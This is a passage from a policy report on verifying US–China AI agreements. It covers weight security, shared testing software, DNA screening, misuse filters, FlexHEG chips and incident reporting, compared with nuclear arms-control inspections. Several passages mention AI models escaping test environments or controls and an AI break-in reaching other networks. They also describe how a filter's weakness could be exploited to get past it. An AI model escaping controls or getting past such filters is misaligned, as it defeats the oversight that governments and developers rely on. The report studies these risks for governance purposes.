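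Inspection could conflict with the standard's purpose. One NIST rule allows only people with the right clearance, authorisation or need for access to enter unescorted. Chinese inspectors would probably not qualify at an American laboratory, so a joint standard would have to provide for escorted visits or rely on digitally signed reports generated by the chips. The inspectors' findings would also need protection, because a list of a laboratory's missing defences would help a thief.

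Each government may also want its rival's model weights to be easy to steal. A security standard that kept out terrorists would make espionage harder too, and neither is likely to say openly how much it values that espionage.

### Shared testing software

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are programs that test AI models and record the results. The International Network used both in its pilot exercise, so they are well past the prototype stage. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither came out of international cooperation.

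The source code is public, so two rivals would not need a trusted third party to hold it. They could choose a version, record its fingerprint and run it on their own isolated computers. Before accepting an update, each would check it for code that altered scores or copied test questions.

Shared software would remove some causes of disagreement, such as the coding fault that lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the pilot. But if every team had used the same faulty code, all would have got the same wrong score and might never have looked for the error. Rivals should therefore repeat a sample of the tests with separate software.

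Bucknall and colleagues consider software that sends questions to a model and stores the answers less risky to share than methods for testing dangerous abilities, because the software reveals little.

### Defences against criminals and terrorists

Neither government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen with help from an AI model. One defence is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers' orders. A screening program compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and many suppliers already use one.

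Rivals could share fingerprints of short pieces of the DNA they consider dangerous, instead of a combined list of sequences that would be useful to an attacker. Suppliers could then compare these with fingerprints of each order. Changing a single letter of the DNA changes the whole fingerprint, so covering every one-letter change to a piece 50 letters long would take another 150 fingerprints, and covering every two-letter change would take about 11,000 more. The shared fingerprints would not keep the sequences completely secret either, because anyone who had them could fingerprint the published genomes of known pathogens and look for matches.

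Another defence is a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a model or dangerous answers from it. Companies already sell such filters, and Bucknall and colleagues cite an early benchmark, BELLS, for measuring how well they work. Bucknall and colleagues think jointly evaluating filters is less risky than jointly evaluating the models themselves. The two sides could agree on how to test filters and share the results while keeping the details of their own filters private. If both used the same filter, either side could exploit a weakness it found to get past the other's.

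Filters do little for open-weight models because users can remove them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG could help by encrypting a model's weights so that they run only on approved devices with the safeguards in place. Developers would then have to stop publishing the weights.

Even a perfect device could not always recognise misuse. A model that searches a program for security flaws performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

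### Common definitions and formats for incidents

When an AI system causes harm or escapes its controls, governments need a way to tell one another what happened. Bucknall and colleagues note that public collections of such cases, including the AI Incidents Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep private. Rivals could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before a state has to report it, and who should receive the report.

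The number of incidents a country reports depends on how it defines an incident. If one country counts every attempt by a model to escape a test environment and reports 40 incidents, while another counts only cases that harmed outsiders and reports three, the second country might still have the more dangerous models.

A common form for reporting incidents would be useful if one like the Hugging Face break-in reached a foreign government's network. The form might cover which systems the model reached, whether anyone told it to attack, whether it was still running, and how defenders could recognise its traffic. Getting this information within hours could help the government decide whether the incident was an accident.

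A state could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The lie would be harder to maintain if the form also required fingerprints of the system's logs, because investigators could later check whether the state had changed the logs. Each country could keep its own database, and no one would need special keys or equipment. Governments could therefore agree on a format now, perhaps for use in the new US–China incident channel.

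### A shared research cluster

Some AI safety experiments need more computing power than university researchers can afford. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a group of states could build a joint cluster for this work and also use it to test verification methods. They compare it to the European physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station, but also mention ITER, an international fusion project that is nine years behind schedule.

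A shared cluster could be useful without being large enough to train a frontier model. At the rate in the earlier example, 300 chips would perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, just under the cap in the 2025 draft agreement. At $40,000 a chip, the hardware would cost about $12 million. Each side could hold a key, every job could require both sides' signatures, and both could read the logs.

A partner could still tamper with the cluster or misuse it, but limiting the cluster to open-weight models and published data would reduce what either side could steal. The United States would also have to let Chinese researchers use advanced chips, which might be difficult even if the cluster were in a third country.

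The United States and China have no such cluster, but if they built one, it would be a good place to test FlexHEG. Petrie and colleagues think that even a small number of internationally verifiable chips would allow useful exercises, such as testing a model without revealing the model or the test questions. Engineers from both sides could also spend months trying to break the devices before either government relied on them.

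### Helping the rival

RAND's concern that safety tools can improve a rival's AI applies to shared software and to filters, since a reliable filter may let a company release a powerful model sooner. Bucknall and colleagues reply that shared software would probably add little to the many tools developers already have. A device that counts operations doesn't make a model more capable.

Better security could also make an agreement harder to verify. A country that learned to protect its chips and weights from thieves could hide them better from foreign intelligence agencies, and much of the verification in any early agreement would depend on those agencies. This is a good reason to develop protection and inspection together, so that no state gets better security without accepting inspection.

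### Who could switch the chips off?

The H20 dispute was partly about remote shutdown, and a FlexHEG that enforced rules would be able to shut chips down by design. If both countries' guarantee processors had to agree, either country could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor could cause sabotage, and suggest using three processors and following the majority, but then the two countries would have to agree on who supplied the third.

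The rules for signatures create a similar problem. If four of five states have to approve a new rule, no single state can impose one, but any two can block it. If the chips also needed four signatures to renew their licences, any two states could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough. A chip would then stop working only if all of those states refused.

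A more serious danger is that one state might find a flaw that lets it bypass the rules on its own chips, then block the update that would fix it. It could then pull ahead of rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie concede that even this possibility might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that no one could trigger it remotely. Another protection they suggest is a permanent minimum size, below which clusters could always run whatever their owners wanted. But if the permanent software that sets this minimum had a flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

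The simplest solution is a device that verifies past work but cannot stop chips. It would give no government control over another's data centres, and a tamper-evident enclosure would be enough to protect it. A state could still openly break the agreement, but the others would find out and could respond at once, because the device would not restrict their chips either. Aarne and Petrie think that such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with automatic enforcement. For the United States and China it is the better starting point, since it removes the shutdown function that Chinese regulators objected to.

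### Readiness and exposure

The table lists the candidate safeguards from most to least ready. The exposure column ranks them from 1, which would reveal the least to a rival, to 6, which would reveal the most. Both rankings are judgements, and a narrow version of any project would expose less than an ambitious one.

| Safeguard | Readiness | Exposure | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
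| Shared testing software | In use among allies | 1 | Almost nothing, if each side keeps its sensitive tests private |
| Incident definitions and formats | Public databases exist, and governments could agree on a format now | 2 | Details of private incidents, once states start to report them |
| Defences against misuse | Companies already use DNA screening and filters | 4 | Which materials each side considers most dangerous, and gaps in its filters |
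| Weight-security standards | A detailed written standard exists, but some of the technology is immature | 5 | Weaknesses in laboratories' defences |
| Shared research cluster | Feasible with existing chips, but needs political approval | 3 | Research methods, but few secrets if the cluster runs only public models |
| FlexHEG | Early prototype work, with years of development left | 6 | Details of chips, servers and data-centre security during design and inspection |

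## What do arms-control inspections show about checking AI?

The safeguards that would let a rival learn the most about a state's AI would also expose most of its secrets. Arms-control negotiators have faced the same problem for about a century and have often failed to solve it.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep arming when an agreement could leave both sides as secure for less money. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, since a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see more than they came to check, and someone who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

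A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state that could arm in secret. A secret programme takes resources worth 1 and has a 20 percent chance of success. Success would leave the state 30 better off than if the agreement had simply collapsed, so the average gain from cheating is 5 (0.2 × 30 − 1), before counting the possible loss of the agreement. The state loses the agreement if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and inspectors discover it, which they do with probability *p*. The average loss is therefore 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*), and cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches 37.5 percent.

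Suppose also that the inspecting state would lose 6 by breaking the agreement, and that inspections certain to catch any cheating would also reveal military secrets worth 12. If the value of the secrets revealed rises in proportion to *p*, the inspecting state will keep the agreement as long as *p* is below 50 percent. Any level of inspection between 37.5 and 50 percent then suits both sides. If the secrets are worth 24, the upper limit falls to 25 percent, and no level is acceptable to both.

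Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Such cases are good evidence that the trade-off can block an agreement, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics.

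How severe the trade-off is for data centres depends on what else the buildings are used for. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at sites that civilian companies own and the press already covers, and more dangerous at sites the military owns. Companies own many of the largest AI data centres, which should make inspections safer. But these data centres may also do work for intelligence agencies, and an inspector who counts the chips could learn how to cut the building's power. The number of chips may itself be sensitive. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few munitions it had, and a government with fewer chips than its rivals believe might have the same worry.

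Traffic fingerprints and sealed facilities are meant to catch more cheating while revealing fewer secrets. In the example, they would lower the 24 back towards 12.

### Four inspection systems

Past agreements have balanced transparency and security in very different ways.

| System | What inspectors counted | Who had access | Cheating caught or missed | Closest AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
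| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material, by type and weight | International inspectors, mainly at declared sites | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | Chip declarations and on-site counts |
| INF, START and New START | Missiles, launchers and, later, warheads | Americans and Russians, within yearly quotas | Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, found an alleged Russian violation of INF | On-site counts and sensors that reveal a single fact |
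| Open Skies | No fixed items; aircraft took photographs | Any member, with the host's staff on board | Revealed limits on access more than hidden weapons | Satellite images and power sensors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | No inspectors | Missed a large Soviet programme | Bans on dangerous research or uses |

### Nuclear accounts, seals and cameras

A state with a comprehensive IAEA safeguards agreement must declare its entire stock of certain nuclear materials, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains. Each plant keeps accounts, in which the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal the closing stock. Inspectors check the accounts with measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. More than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards, according to the IAEA, and in 2021 inspectors verified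 about 27,900 seals.

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they have to notice the loss. For the amount, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly what someone might need to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the timing, it uses the "conversion time", the time needed to turn the material into bomb components. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

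An AI agreement could use similar figures, such as 32,000 chips and the 90 days they need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the significant quantity of plutonium fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 8 kg to 1.3 kg after one year and to about 220 grams after two, and the IAEA would have to keep redesigning its inspections.

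Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are whole objects with serial numbers and an honest count should be exact. A plant that handled 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could be off by 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, even if no one had cheated.

Some of the concealment methods the IAEA lists for nuclear material would also work with chips. A state might borrow nuclear material from another plant until the inspectors leave, or replace missing fuel with dummies. With chips, it could fill empty racks with chips from elsewhere, or put old chips in the cases of new ones. Inspectors could check serial numbers at several sites on the same day, and test some of the chips with a calculation that only the declared type of chip could finish in time.

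### Iraq's undeclared programme

All parts of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, which IAEA inspectors visited twice a year before 1991. The areas they saw covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). They had access to four places among hundreds of buildings, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a report from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

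After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear weapons material and admit inspectors. According to FAS, Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out its uranium enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a weapon.

The inspectors found one of the first clues in the electricity supply. Iraq said its site at Tarmiya made transformers, but Thorne reports that the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that use. Veterans of America's wartime bomb programme later studied photographs of the buildings. New intelligence about Iraq's use of magnets to enrich uranium helped make the site's purpose much clearer.

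Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Inspectors went to the military camp where the discs had been taken, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly 100 vehicles loaded with the equipment. Days later Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

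These discoveries support the proposal to compare a site's power use with its declared work. They give less reason to expect that a state would willingly accept such checks, because Iraq had just lost a war and faced sanctions. Even then, according to an IAEA document, it misled inspectors about where it had developed centrifuges.

Inspections were also too infrequent. Iraq had planned to finish converting reactor fuel into metal by April 1991, but bombing stopped the work in January. Converting used fuel takes one to three months, and inspections were six months apart, so a state could divert the fuel after one inspection and finish converting it before the next. A 90-day AI training run could also start and finish between two such inspections.

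In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. States do not have to accept it, although the IAEA urges them to, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*.

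In one year's results, reported by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. For another 60, it was still investigating whether there were undeclared activities. For 45 countries without an Additional Protocol in force, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. An AI agreement that let inspectors into only declared data centres would likewise give assurance only about those centres.

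### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not monitor them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman describe how American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited sensitive American factories.

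The negotiators settled on a narrower arrangement that let inspectors stay outside one missile factory on each side and check what came out. At the Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides knew that inspectors might miss some violations. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

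This is a better precedent for an AI monitoring device than the treaty's missile counts. A network tap or guarantee processor would also have to establish one fact about an object without revealing its secrets. Later work on information barriers, which confirm that an object is a warhead while hiding its design, follows the same principle. But the INF sensor only had to distinguish between a few known missiles, whereas an AI monitoring device would have to describe a computation that its owner could disguise in software.

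INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, five years after the accusation. This delay gives some support to the claim by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American research organisation, that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging arms control. An analysis in War on the Rocks counters that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Even so, a five-year delay would make detection nearly useless in an AI agreement, where a cheating state might need only months to catch up.

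The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. It simplified counting by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Converting different AI chips to H100-equivalents is similar and has the same weakness, since the agreed number may differ from what the equipment can do.

Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when they moved one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, where the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count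 them without seeing their design.

If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be about 10 percent. The two governments could tolerate missing some violations because a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between arsenals of 1,550. As Coe and Vaynman point out, a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on training runs above a certain size is more like a limit of zero, because a single secret run might produce the dangerous model.

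New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, after more than 300 had taken place. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, amid the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The counting methods had worked for years, but they depended on each government continuing to admit the other's inspectors.

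### Photographs from agreed aircraft

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Each country had to accept a set number of flights a year. The host's experts examined the aircraft and cameras beforehand and flew with the visiting crew. Ordinary cameras could show details no smaller than about 30 cm, which was enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs.

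An AI agreement could set similar limits on power meters or thermal cameras. For example, a meter that reported only hourly averages for a whole hall could help show whether 5,000 undeclared chips were running while revealing little about any one job. Both sides would test the meter before installation and receive the same readings. Aerial photographs would add little, because commercial satellites already show data centres from above.

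Members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on which sensors their aircraft could carry, but they still disputed where the aircraft could fly. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic Sea, and the United States responded with restrictions of its own. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021, though other members remained. The United States needed the flights less than its smaller allies did because it had powerful satellites. A government may similarly lose interest in AI monitoring if it can learn as much by spying.

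### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a very large secret programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention failed to detect the programme and that defectors exposed it. An earlier sign came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to investigate.

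In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not reliably catch cheats and would endanger biological defence and commercial secrets. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, had lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s.

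Both American objections were plausible. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and its owner can clean it before a visit. Inspectors thorough enough to determine how the tank had been used might also have learned how a company made its products. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft may have been too weak to meet the transparency requirement and too intrusive to meet the security requirement. Still, the decision left the convention with no inspections.

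A ban on certain AI research or uses would face much the same problem, because a search for security flaws can help either a defender or an attacker. Biology also resembles AI in that dangerous products are easy to multiply. A small vial of bacteria can be grown into any amount, and a file of model weights can be copied. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a reasonable guide to monitoring chips, but the Biological Weapons Convention is probably a better guide to controlling finished models.

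### Which IAEA tools could AI inspectors use?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools the IAEA uses. The agency compares what states report with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, so evidence from one source may contradict a false statement in another. Krawec judges each tool by how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would require international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start.

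| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, research, trade and other public information | Public database of model releases, chip shipments and incidents | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what agreements require | Developers publish incidents, audits and red-teaming results | Medium, because companies must agree |
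| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because a central body would need the power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Software predicts how relevant each item is, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for the countries they follow.

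These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would catch cheating. A public database would help reveal contradictions, but it would rarely contain proof of a secret project. Newspapers had speculated for years about hidden nuclear work in Iraq, yet inspectors had no hard information until 1991. The hardware list, which Krawec rates lowest, would be the most useful of the three because inspectors could compare it with the chips in the building.

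Krawec may also be too pessimistic about that list. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed inventories of their nuclear missiles under New START without a central agency. Two governments with the political will could do the same for chips if each required its data-centre operators to report to it.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Advanced chips and enriched uranium are both scarce and hard to make, though they have less in common after production. The chip industry is in some ways more concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

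Most AI chips have ordinary uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian benefits. In arms talks between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. A data centre is as easy to see as a battleship, but its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work much faster than any aircraft factory could change its production.

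Uranium also leaves physical traces, so dust from a wall can show inspectors that someone enriched it in a room, even after the equipment has gone. Chips emit no telltale radiation, and a finished computation leaves no such residue. Unless someone recorded the work at the time, inspectors who arrived a week after a secret run might find only idle servers.

The most important difference between nuclear material and an AI model is that the model can be copied. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium or remove it from the country, as they did with six grams that Iraq had secretly made. A state that has trained a forbidden model can copy the weights before inspectors arrive, and surrendering one copy doesn't show that no others exist. Inspectors who find low-enriched uranium missing may have months before anyone could turn it into a bomb, but they would have to detect a forbidden training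 run before it ends.

How well inspections work therefore depends on what an agreement covers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some agreements but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Large data centres are few and fixed in place, but to check a drone's software, inspectors would have to examine the drone itself, and military officials refused that kind of access in earlier negotiations.

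### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 several public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. In Belfield's later outline, the agency would set safety standards for the largest models, monitor whether countries follow them, and share the benefits of AI with countries that comply. A companion treaty would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the nuclear material that countries without safeguards can import.

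Belfield proposes starting with allied testing institutes and international summits, and adding inspections later. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring features, which should expose far less sensitive information than a search of the whole building. Nuclear safeguards also grew gradually. They first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the IAEA's standard agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency's founding. AI inspections may have less time to develop, because algorithmic progress could make large clusters unnecessary for dangerous models in well under 13 years. Belfield acknowledges that this would make the plan much less compelling.

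Critics have said that governments do not agree on AI's dangers, and Belfield answers that tests of new models will provide evidence about them. Critics have also said that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield answers that training needs huge physical facilities, but this is convincing only for large training runs, not for copied weights. A third objection is that the IAEA itself has failed, and Belfield answers that most assessments of it are favourable. That is fair if the standard is whether safeguards have helped, though Iraq shows how much they could miss.

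A more serious objection is that the IAEA was never meant to restrain the strongest powers. It checks mainly that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. In those five, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities that the states had offered for inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In AI, the United States and China are the countries that most need checking.

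Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage. An allies-only agency could stop its members from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would give neither the United States nor China much assurance about the other. Belfield's chip treaty would at least let China regain access to advanced chips by accepting inspections, though that offer will lose value as China makes better chips of its own.

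New START is the closer model for the United States and China. It gave each side the same rights and needed no international agency to run the inspections. But the American and Russian arsenals were of similar size, so both sides could accept equal limits. China has considerably fewer advanced AI chips than the United States, so an equal cap on chips would require the United States to give up a lead that its export controls are meant to protect.

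## When have rivals built safeguards and verification tools together?

Rivals need instruments and procedures that both sides trust before they can inspect each other. Near the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tested some together to try to settle a dispute over a numerical limit on nuclear tests. That limit resembles a cap on training compute in several ways.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

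In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits. The Americans most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would interfere least with their own weapons programme.

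According to the Federation of American Scientists, both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. Neither ratified the treaty for many years, and they could not agree on how to measure an explosion.

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant stations record their size, or magnitude. Analysts work out the yield from a formula: magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + a correction for local geology. The United States derived *A* and *B* mainly from its own earlier tests in Nevada, whose yields it knew. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily. Without the right correction, the formula overestimates the yield of Soviet tests.

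American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska had an estimated yield of 300 kilotons under the Nevada formula. With an error that large, any test above 40 kilotons would have appeared to break the treaty.

In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. A year later its scientific advisers accepted that the estimates needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they were anxious not to miss a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) concluded that failing to account properly for geology had produced false claims of cheating.

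To remedy this, the treaty's original protocol called for each side to give the other the yields of some past tests, so that both could calculate the right correction. But the exchange would happen only after ratification, which some senators opposed because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

Defence officials also misdescribed the uncertainty in seismic estimates to Congress. In the 1970s these estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The officials said the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, and the Soviet Union could not control which way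 the error would go.

Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of two, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2^(1/√*n*). With three methods this is about 1.5, so estimates for a 150-kiloton test would usually fall between 100 and 225 kilotons.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

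President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

The US government expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within 30 percent in familiar kinds of rock. But it needed careful preparation, because a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable could shift a yield estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50.

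In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the argument with experiments that let each side check the other's methods. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in 1988. The United States set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union set off one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both sides measured both explosions with cables, and seismologists estimated the yields separately.

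| Explosion | Method | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August 1988 | American cables | About 155–163 kilotons |
| Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Soviet seismic stations | 140 kilotons |
| Kazakhstan, 14 September 1988 | Seismic waves | 113 kilotons |

The Nevada figures come from reports by the Washington Post and the Soviet news agency TASS, which van der Vink and Paine cite. The Kazakhstan figure comes from Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989).

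The American test had therefore measured above the limit by the method Washington preferred and below it by the method Washington dismissed, as TASS pointed out. American officials said the test was below the limit, and they may well have been right, because an instrument accurate to within 30 percent could give readings of up to about 180 kilotons for a true yield of 140. But a Soviet test with the same readings would probably have strengthened the accusations of cheating.

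The US government refused to release the official data from the Soviet explosion, although the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to publication. Both governments could examine the results, but independent scientists had to work from press reports and their own seismic records.

### From the experiment to ratification

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol on 1 June 1990. It let each side use cables at the test site and seismic stations in the other's country to monitor any test above 50 kilotons. Each side could also inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. These thresholds were well below the limit so that a country trying to cheat would have to disguise a large explosion as a very small one.

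The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) describes how the Soviet Union might evade the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. It could muffle a 300-kiloton explosion in an enormous underground cavity so that it looked like 35 kilotons. The cavity would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years to dig, and the United States might still notice. A test slightly above the limit could escape detection, but American experts could think of no reason for the Soviet Union to conduct one.

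To protect secrets, the protocol also let the hosts escort visitors at all times, examine their equipment and insist on "anti-intrusiveness devices" that limited what the instruments could pick up. The committee still expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the visits and complained that nobody had fully assessed the risks at the Nevada site.

The Senate consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet explosion.

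The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification. But Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used the technical dispute to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the host announces a test in advance, so it cannot catch secret tests under a ban. A Pentagon official who had just left the government wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue.

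Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. But Congress's technology office also found in 1988 that cables would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The Senate committee reported that on-site measurements had helped to calibrate the seismic formula and had lowered American estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests. The experiment therefore had some technical value, but if both governments had been willing, better data could have settled much of the argument ten years earlier.

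### A similar experiment for compute

A verifier that estimates a rival's computing from its electricity use faces the same kind of problem as the seismologists. It must convert an outside measurement into a different quantity, and the conversion depends on local conditions that the rival knows better.

Two states could calibrate their methods with a small joint experiment in which each hosts a training run of 10^22 FLOP on 300 chips. At the rate in the earlier example, the run would take about 23 hours and use about 9,700 kilowatt-hours. If the visitors assumed the chips were half as efficient as they are, they would estimate 5 × 10^21 FLOP from the electricity meter. The host would then show them its records, both sides would recompute a sample, and the visitors would correct their formula. Any open model design would do, so neither side would need to use a secret one.

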